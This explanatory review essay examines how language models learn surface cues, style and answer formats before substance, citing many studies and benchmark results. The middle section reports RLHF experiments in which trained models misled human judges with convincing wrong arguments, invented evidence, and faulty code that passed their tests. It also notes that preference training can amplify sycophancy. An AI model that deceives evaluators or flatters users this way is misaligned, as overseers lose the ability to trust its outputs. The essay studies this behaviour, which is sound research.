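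GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, the usual choice on the internet. When the shift was 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, so the model may have used some of the coded text, but it filled in the rest with fluent English. Similarly, it could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

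The reversal result comes closest to showing a surface cue overriding a skill the model has. A model that succeeds 97% of the time can clearly reverse a list, yet it failed almost half the time when the correct answer was an unlikely one. The cipher result is less clear because GPT-4 was not good at the cipher, and a weak skill leaves more room for guesswork.

These effects are smaller in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first such model. It did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, while older models had shown large gaps between the two. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

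Some of the remaining effect of frequency showed up only in harder tests or in the number of tokens o1 used. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words (100% and 99.9%), but used far more tokens for the second-letter version, which is rarer.

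Later models have largely overcome at least one related weakness, miscounting letters. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models five letter-counting questions, a hundred times each. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no errors either way, so the other four must have averaged about 70% without reasoning and 99% with it. The questions did not compare common answers with rare ones, so the result doesn't show whether frequency still influences the models on harder tasks.

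### Sentence templates that stand in for meaning

A surface cue can also be the grammatical pattern of a whole sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

To create such a habit, the researchers gave OLMo 2 models extra training on about 21,600 statements of fact from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical template. For example, one sentence about countries linked a place to its country with the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then tested the models on the same facts in altered sentences, using either the usual template or one from another kind of fact. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion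 parameters.

| Wording | Usual template | Template of another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites within the same template did not affect accuracy, while changing the template cut it by more than half. Smaller models showed a similar pattern. But random words ruined performance even in the familiar template, so the grammatical pattern alone was not enough. In this experiment, the model did not reproduce the behaviour in the Paris example.

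The drop across templates may also be due to how the sentences were written. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, so no sentence stated whether it was about a country, a genre or an employer. The template was one of the few clues to which fact the sentence was about. A model that used it was learning a useful cue from the data, and might have relied on it less if the sentences had stated the relation.

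Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models for the effect, using standard prompts for judging whether a short message is positive or negative. When they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with templates they classed as familiar and 36% with unfamiliar ones. OLMo 2 scored 85% and 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

However, Shaib and colleagues could not see which templates a model had learned, so they classed a template as familiar for a given message if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording. The "unfamiliar" prompts were therefore ones the model had just failed. The model would probably do worse on close variants of those prompts whatever had caused the failure, so the drop shows that models are sensitive to phrasing but is weak evidence that they rely on templates instead of meaning. The researchers call the GPT-4o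 and Llama results speculative because they do not know whether those models were trained on these prompts. They also did not test reasoning models.

Other work makes it more plausible that models pick up such habits from their training data. In an experiment with invented people, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) linked the phrasing of questions to an attribute such as profession during fine-tuning. The stronger the link, the less accurately the model answered questions about people it should have learned about. The facts about those people had not changed, so the link seems to have overridden them.

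*CausalFlip* (2026), a test of judgements about cause and effect, shows how hard it is to remove surface cues. Its makers arranged the questions so that matching similar meanings would lead a model to the wrong answer. They found that models could still exploit patterns in the phrasing, so they wrote a second version of each type of question and mixed the two at random.

### When the cue decides and knowledge only nudges

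In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. The short distance is a cue that favours walking in almost every other situation. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests models on brainteasers, reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions with a hidden physical requirement like this one. It attributes the errors to the models failing to use knowledge they have.

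Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the cue and the knowledge combine. They asked seven models about distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop, and recorded the log-odds of walking over driving. If the need for the car had settled the matter, the models would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the results were close to

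log-odds for car wash ≈ log-odds for coffee shop + shift

The shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. So knowledge about the car moved the answer towards driving by a roughly constant amount, while distance still mattered almost as much as it did for coffee. Six of the seven models switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving, but its answers followed the same kind of curve. It only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make driving the more likely answer, by roughly 5 to 1. So a correct answer to the car-wash question does not prove that the model gave it because of the requirement.

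For this reason, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removed the requirement. In one pair, the edit replaced a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. A model that uses the requirement should change its answer, while one that always picks the safer option will not. The table shows how often some of the ten models they tested chose the option that the requirement called for.

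| | When the requirement applied | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The best models scored close to people, though the human scores are inflated because the researchers chose the questions partly by how well people agreed on them. Most of the models' errors were now of the opposite kind, in which they applied a requirement that was no longer there. The exception was questions where an object had to be present, like the car at the car wash. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. In such cases, a familiar cue still often outweighed knowledge the models almost certainly had.

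In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found much higher failure rates with 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out but full of numbers that suggested a calculation. Examples included carrying water in a slotted spoon and lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and the worst model 8.8%. More numbers in the request made failure more likely. But the researchers had revised and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use.

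Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models made these errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge. When a model had noticed the problem but carried out the task anyway, the researchers asked it about the underlying fact without the surrounding story. All four models they checked answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so in these cases the framing had clearly overridden what the models knew. The researchers did not repeat the check for cases in which the model had shown no sign of noticing the problem, so some of those errors may reflect missing knowledge.

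Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check first whether the task was possible considerably raised the scores of both models they tried. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that became more likely to treat any request as impossible would also have scored better. Li and colleagues used their pairs to test for this, trying three similar instructions on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by about 4 percentage points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place was missing, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent requirements 31 points more often but hardly changed its answers when the requirements were real.

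## Style and correctness during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model already writes grammatical text by the end of pretraining, so if presentation leads again in post-training, it must lead in other ways, such as tone, layout, or where the model puts its final answer. Such a lead could also have a new cause, because some later stages score a model's answers by how they look to a judge, whereas pretraining scores the model against text that people wrote.

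### What each method rewards

*Supervised fine-tuning* applies the pretraining loss to good answers that developers have collected, so it trains the model to match their tone and layout as well as their facts.

In *reinforcement learning from human preferences* (often called RLHF), people first choose the better of two answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the score predicts approval, it reflects correctness only as far as the judges could recognise it.

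*Reinforcement learning from checked answers* replaces the judge with a program that checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. The program usually reads the answer from one fixed place, such as inside a box or after the word "Answer", so a correct answer anywhere else may score zero.

For supervised fine-tuning, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect models to learn format before ability. A model can learn a format from a few examples because there are few possibilities to choose between, whereas an ability involves many more possibilities. Every example also shows the format, but few show how to solve any one kind of problem. If a task has 100 equally common kinds of problem, it takes about 520 random examples, on average, to include each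 kind at least once. These arguments rest on simplified theoretical models.

### The claim that alignment is mostly style

The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis of *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. *LIMA* used 1,000, with varied requests but answers in a consistent style.

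*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, as *OpenScholar* (2024) quotes it, found that pretrained models and their aligned versions behave almost identically at most token positions. This seemed to support the hypothesis, but many tokens in an answer are easy to predict, and a single one can decide whether the answer is right. For example, two models that write "The capital of Australia is" and then name different cities agree on five words out of six.

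*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) provides a more direct test by comparing models trained on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as school mathematics problems. The task examples gave far better results on the task, so a thousand examples can teach more than a chat style. But they may have helped the model use what it had already learned without teaching it any new mathematics, and they also showed it the kind of answer the test requires.

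Part of the disagreement is about the word "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces it with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. When the program could use a pretrained model, a few kilobytes were sometimes enough for strong results in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. A list of the world's countries and capitals is about as long, so most of the ability must have come from the model. Post-training made that ability easier to access. Strong performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes after pretraining, but less than a kilobyte could be enough after post-training.

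These results support the hypothesis's first claim, that most ability comes from pretraining, more than its second, that later training mainly changes style. Making an ability easier to use can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Reasoning may be another exception. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning is less superficial than earlier work on alignment suggested, and cites a study in which performance kept improving as post-training data grew.

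### Models that copied ChatGPT's manner

In 2023, many developers tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this approach on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In blind comparisons on 255 requests, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

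On tests with fixed answers, however, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations did not improve accuracy on general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes reduced it. In one example, a user asked how one learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was entirely wrong.

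Gudibande and colleagues also varied the amount of imitation data, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The crowd workers' ratings soon levelled off, while accuracy stayed flat or fell, so more data did not help it catch up with style. This is probably because the conversations contained little of the material tested and, as the invented biographies showed, models learn new facts poorly in fine-tuning. Style was easier to copy because nearly every conversation demonstrated it. When the researchers instead used about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in the factual test, accuracy rose substantially and came close to ChatGPT's.

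### When approval rises and correctness does not

The good answers used in fine-tuning at least contain correct facts, but preference training may reward an answer for looking correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately on two tasks. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

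The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes for each, while the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For the arguments, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and the other on general preferences from a public website. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The table compares the judgements before and after reinforcement learning.

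| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Arguments, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

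A standard formula shows why this can happen. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If training finds the best balance between the reward and this penalty, the odds of the model giving one answer over another become

new odds = old odds · e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If a persuasive answer scores 0.5 more than a plain one and β is 0.25, its odds rise about sevenfold. If a right and a wrong answer receive the same reward, their odds stay the same. Unlike the weak patterns in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, correctness would not catch up with longer training, because nothing in the reward favours it. The lead of presentation here comes from the information behind the reward, and simplicity bias is not needed to explain it.

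Wen and colleagues checked this by training models on actual correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

Their main experiment gave the reward models even less information than its description suggested. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model for the arguments received the text that the questions were about. The model being trained received only a short piece of it, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from that piece. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

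They then repeated the experiment with a general reward model, a newer assistant model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to argue before choosing. When both the assistant and the reward model had the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the assistant's text and hid it from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Whether the same training method improved correctness therefore depended on access to the text, but the effects of the assistant's access and the reward model's access can't be separated because both changed together.

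Chandna and colleagues did not test human judges or the task-specific reward, and they did not repeat the programming experiment. Their result weakens the claim that ordinary preference training misleads people, but it does not show that the training is safe. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that hiding the text from the reward model was realistic, since people with little time cannot check long documents either. That is true of some judges, but even a hurried reader has more information than a reward model that never receives the document.

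In the corrected run, the model learned the format first, but this delayed correct answers only briefly. Accuracy dipped during the first 75 of 536 steps, when the model often failed to finish its answer in the required format, and then climbed.

Newer work on preference training has concentrated on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. According to the summary of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), preference training can strengthen sycophancy when answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers always loses some of what the judge cares about. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by 23 points under a reward model trained on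 human preferences once the relevant text was available, which suggests that the damage varies.

### Learning where to put the answer

Persuasive arguments don't affect a program that checks answers, but the program can miss a correct answer that is in the wrong place. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a small model attempted about 53,000 mathematics problems eight times each. It scored 3.5% when the program required the word "Answer" before the result, and 43.4% when the researchers scored the same responses by their meaning.

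One can split the average reward into two factors:

average reward = q · u

Here q is the share of responses in which the program finds an answer, and u is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose q is 0.1 and u is 0.7, so the reward is 0.07. Perfect formatting alone would raise the reward to 0.7, while perfect mathematics alone would raise it only to 0.1. Early in training, the model therefore gains far more from learning the format. Once q is close to 1, only better answers can raise the reward much further.

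Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured gains in formatting and correctness on school mathematics. Their strict scorer accepted only a number after four hash marks. Their lenient scorer also accepted that format, but used the last number in the response when it was missing. After 100 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 11% to 75% on the strict score, but only from about 71% to 75% on the lenient one. Better formatting accounted for 93% of the strict gain. Before this training, rewording the request was enough to raise the model's strict score to 54%. People who read a sample of responses estimated that correct answers rose by 2 to 5 percentage points, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no gain.

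A model can also keep using the new format when told to use another. Chang, Zhang and Wu trained a larger Qwen model to put its answers in a box, then asked it to use the hash marks. Before training, it had followed that instruction 95% of the time. In four of five training runs, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, nearly always because the model used the box instead. In the fifth, it rose slightly.

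In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model with a reward for correct answers and another with a reward for any final answer that a program could read as mathematics, right or wrong. On competition problems, the two copies improved almost identically for the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the copy rewarded for format hardly improved, even after 100 steps, while the copy rewarded for correct answers improved further.

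The table shows six models' average scores on three sets of competition problems. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math, 1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen-Math, 7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen-Math, 72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
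| Llama 3.1, 8B, with extra training | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mistral, 7B, mathematics version | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

The 85% figure therefore does not hold for every model family. Small differences in the table mean little because one of the three sets has only 30 problems, so a single problem in that set moves the average by about 1.1 points.

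A format reward can also improve more than format. In another test of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 87.3% of answers were well formed and 61.7% were correct before training. The correctness reward raised these figures to 95.0% and 74.0%. If only well-formed answers can count as correct, the share of well-formed answers that were correct rose from 71% to 78% under the correctness reward, but only to 73% under the format reward. On that assumption, better formatting explains a little under half of the improvement from the correctness reward, much less than the early curves suggest.

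Xin and colleagues also added a reward for length, which was highest when an answer was half the maximum length. The combined reward beat the correctness reward for three of the six models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (56.8% against 53.0%), and did worse for the other three. Since it contained no information about which answers were right, the models must have drawn on mathematics they had already learned. Xin and colleagues expect the method to achieve little when the starting model is weak.

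Better formatting can also look like an ability that carries over to new subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested 7-billion-parameter models before and after training on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other fields. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs taken mostly from public code, several of which looked first for a boxed answer. With a program that also read answers stated in ordinary text, the gain on the same responses was 4.0 points. So 82% of the apparent gain came from a change in where the models put their answers.

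For a model with 32 billion parameters and a different training method, Lyu estimated the share at only 2%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That model already used the box when asked, so it had little left to learn about format. Lyu could not tell whether the low share was due to the model's size, its earlier training or the different method.

### What happens after the format is learned

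Gains from better formatting end once nearly every answer is in the right place, but training can continue. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training mostly strengthened features for line breaks, the boundaries between steps, mathematical notation and arithmetic signs. About 86% of this happened in the first 50 training steps.

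To test whether these features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added them artificially to the original model. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, and the share both correct and in that format rose from 5% to 19%. Both figures were close to the trained model's. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less.

They then restarted training from its apparent plateau and ran it for 2,000 more steps. Correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%, and 98% of answers were now in the required format. The reported scores fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain about 13 problems. This is therefore only modest evidence that correctness keeps improving after the format has been learned.

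Other researchers taught the format first and then recorded separate rewards for format and accuracy. In *Segmentation before Answering* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to mark parts of an image before answering questions about it. Its format reward was high from the start of reinforcement learning, while its accuracy reward climbed from about 0.35 to over 0.55. In *VIDEOP2R* (2025), which used questions about videos, format rewards stayed close to 1 throughout while accuracy rewards rose. Learning the format can't explain the improvement in accuracy in either case, although rewards during training don't measure how well a model handles new problems.

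Programming gives similar evidence on a larger model. *iCoder-27B* (2026) rewarded a model for code that ran successfully. Between steps 20 and 160, the model's average success rate on six validation measures rose from 45.8% to 54.3%, and the training reward was still rising at step 200. About 59% of the improvement came in roughly the first hundred steps, so the improvement was much more gradual than the 15-step jump in Xin and colleagues' experiment. The paper has no separate curve for format, so some of the early gain may come from learning to produce code that runs at all.

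Further training can make a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding new abilities. In a separate test, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a mathematics model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. The improvement still matters a great deal to someone who asks only once.

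Models can also lose abilities as they gain others. *RLoop* (2025) found that a model kept solving new problems throughout training but forgot how to solve some old ones, so its overall score could stall. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tracked which problems a small DeepSeek model could solve given many attempts. On one set of olympiad problems, by step 30 the model had gained the ability to solve 13 problems and lost the ability to solve 22. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. A model can therefore become more accurate on its first attempt while solving a narrower range of problems overall.

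## Whether the gap closes with larger and newer models

Most of the evidence so far follows a single model through its training. Making models larger or replacing them with newer ones need not have the same effect as training one for longer. A newer model may differ in size, training text, post-training, tools, and how long it reasons before answering. It can therefore be more accurate than an older one for reasons unrelated to the order in which a model learns surface patterns and meaning.

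### Small models that stop at fluent text

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints of six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six trained on the same data, 300 billion tokens in total. The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

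After a tenth of training, the models had stopped improving on many tokens, mainly prepositions, articles and punctuation. If a small model had stopped improving on a token, larger models had too. But smaller models were still improving on tokens that the largest had already learned.

Xia and colleagues then looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. They tried sentences with random words inserted and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but larger models gave even these a higher probability. Larger models still do better on multiple-choice tests because the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers widens as models grow.

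The search succeeded when the researchers generated text from the difference between two models' predictions:

score of a token = p(small model) − p(large model)

Discarding tokens with negative scores and rescaling the remaining scores to add up to 1 produced sentences such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great" with models of 125 million and 30 billion parameters. That sentence is grammatical, but "it wasn't all that great" is odd after "fortunately".

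The method was bound to produce text that the smaller of the two models predicted better than the larger one did. Models of other sizes also predicted the text worse the larger they were, which is more informative because they had no part in generating it. During training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model first got better at predicting this text and later got worse, while the smallest model only got better. Xia and colleagues judged the text fluent but ungrounded by reading samples, so this is weaker evidence about facts than a test of knowledge would be.

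In this family, increasing model size had much the same effect as further training, and models with the same perplexity made similar predictions whatever their size. Michaelov and colleagues likewise found the early stages in models of every size. But Chan and colleagues' comparisons of countries showed that some small models never reach the later stages, so the early lead can be permanent in a small model even if it is temporary in a larger one.

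### Knowledge needs size and programming needs text

If size and training time were fully interchangeable, all skills would benefit equally from either. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this by fixing the amount of computation and varying how they spent it. The cost of training is roughly

computation ≈ 6 · parameters · tokens

Their smallest budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one twice as large on half as much text. At each of nine budgets, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to factual questions, and the size that gave the lowest loss on program code. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is harder to define.

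Roberts and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, the best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the models with the lowest loss on general text. The best models for code were smaller and trained on more text. The mix of data could have caused this, since about 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code. The researchers therefore changed the proportions and trained models again at the smallest budget. The best model size for each skill increased with that skill's share of the data, but at equal shares, facts still needed more parameters than code.

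They suggest that facts are harder to compress. A rule of a programming language applies to many programs, whereas knowing the capital of Australia does not help with the capital of Canada. This would also make the rare facts in Michaud and colleagues' theory especially hard for small models to learn.

Roberts and colleagues' result fits with Xia and colleagues' because the differences are moderate. The choice of test text changed the best model size by more than 30% at the smallest budget, and by less, but still over 10%, at the three largest. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller still in today's leading models.

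Still, there is no reason to expect every part of substance to catch up at the same time. A small model trained on a great deal of text might be good at programming but poor at recalling obscure facts. The newest models are uneven too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index made by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

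### The argument from ceilings

The simplest argument that the lead is temporary is that grammar scores have little room to rise. They level off early in pretraining, and a model that passes 95% of grammar tests can gain at most 5 more points. If newer models are much better, most of the improvement must be in something other than grammar. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues still described a clear gap between formal and functional competence, though they noted that intensive post-training had already improved reasoning markedly.

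Two tests show how quickly substance has improved since then.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the original 48, or 13%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 97.6% on a revised version, which would be 40 of 41 problems. The model later solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the original problems and their solutions, but this access is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because Claude Fable 5.1, from a rival company, scored 87.8%.

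Better formatting cannot explain much of it either, since Lyu found almost no false gain in a model that already put its answer in the expected place.

The Remote Labor Index covers work that is harder to mark. Its 240 real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis, took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best score was 2.5% when the test came out. By July 2026 it was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

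Part of this rise came from the software around the models. In the July tests, a second agent opened the finished files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent faulty work back. The model that scored 16.1% also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Such changes make finished work more accurate without changing what a model learned in pretraining or when it learned it.

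The argument from ceilings is convincing evidence that substance is improving faster than presentation. Grammar has almost stopped improving, while mathematics and practical work have improved enormously. On a fixed test, substance can also catch up in the sense that scores get close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4, which leaves it little more room to improve there than models have in grammar.

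But that ceiling is a limit of the test, because researchers can write harder problems once models have solved a set. The rules that make "keys are" correct and "keys is" wrong stay the same. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. Whether substance has caught up therefore depends on how hard the chosen task is.

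### Questions beyond what a model knows

Even if every skill eventually catches up with presentation, some questions will always be too hard for a given model. It can answer these wrongly in English as good as that of its correct answers, so presentation could still be ahead of accuracy on those questions.

How often readers meet such errors depends on how much the model knows and on what it does when it doesn't know:

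share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − a) · h

Here a is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, and h is the hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. It declines to answer the rest or gets them only partly right. A model with 60% accuracy and a 90% hallucination rate is wrong on 36% of all questions. If it learned to decline more often and its hallucination rate fell to 25%, it would be wrong on 10%, without having learned any new facts.

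In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a test that measures both. It asks for facts from areas such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses points for guessing wrongly but not for declining to answer. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. The table does this for the model with the highest accuracy in each of three sets of results from the testing company Artificial Analysis: those its *AA-Omniscience* page listed in April 2026, those it listed in September, and those from its revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

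| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The revised test left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the last row probably understates the progress. Complete answers from the most accurate model were wrong about 39% of the time in April and 13% of the time on the revised test. Fluent errors have become much rarer, but when Fable 5.2 does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

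The improvement in the table comes mostly from greater knowledge, but in other models it comes mainly from less guessing. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for that model, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If accuracy had risen from 56% to 60%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40% of all questions to 20%, and greater knowledge alone would account for only about 4 of those 20 points.

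Larger or more knowledgeable models do not necessarily guess less. In Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the three most accurate models, had rates over three times as high. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it gets few right.

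On the revised test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, well below Fable 5.2's 79%. But it was wrong on at most 4% of all questions, while Fable 5.2 was wrong on 12%. A user choosing between them therefore has to decide whether getting more right answers matters more than avoiding wrong ones. At the edge of its knowledge, a model can still write well without being wrong, because it can say "I don't know."

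These questions are difficult by design, so the rates do not show how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI's hallucination test gives much lower figures, 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Very rare facts are harder to test because someone has to know the answers. Monperrus (2026) solved this in *MonperrusBench* by asking 29 models about his own life. He also found that leading models were good at identifying known errors in such answers, with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of the errors it flags that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

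### What search changes

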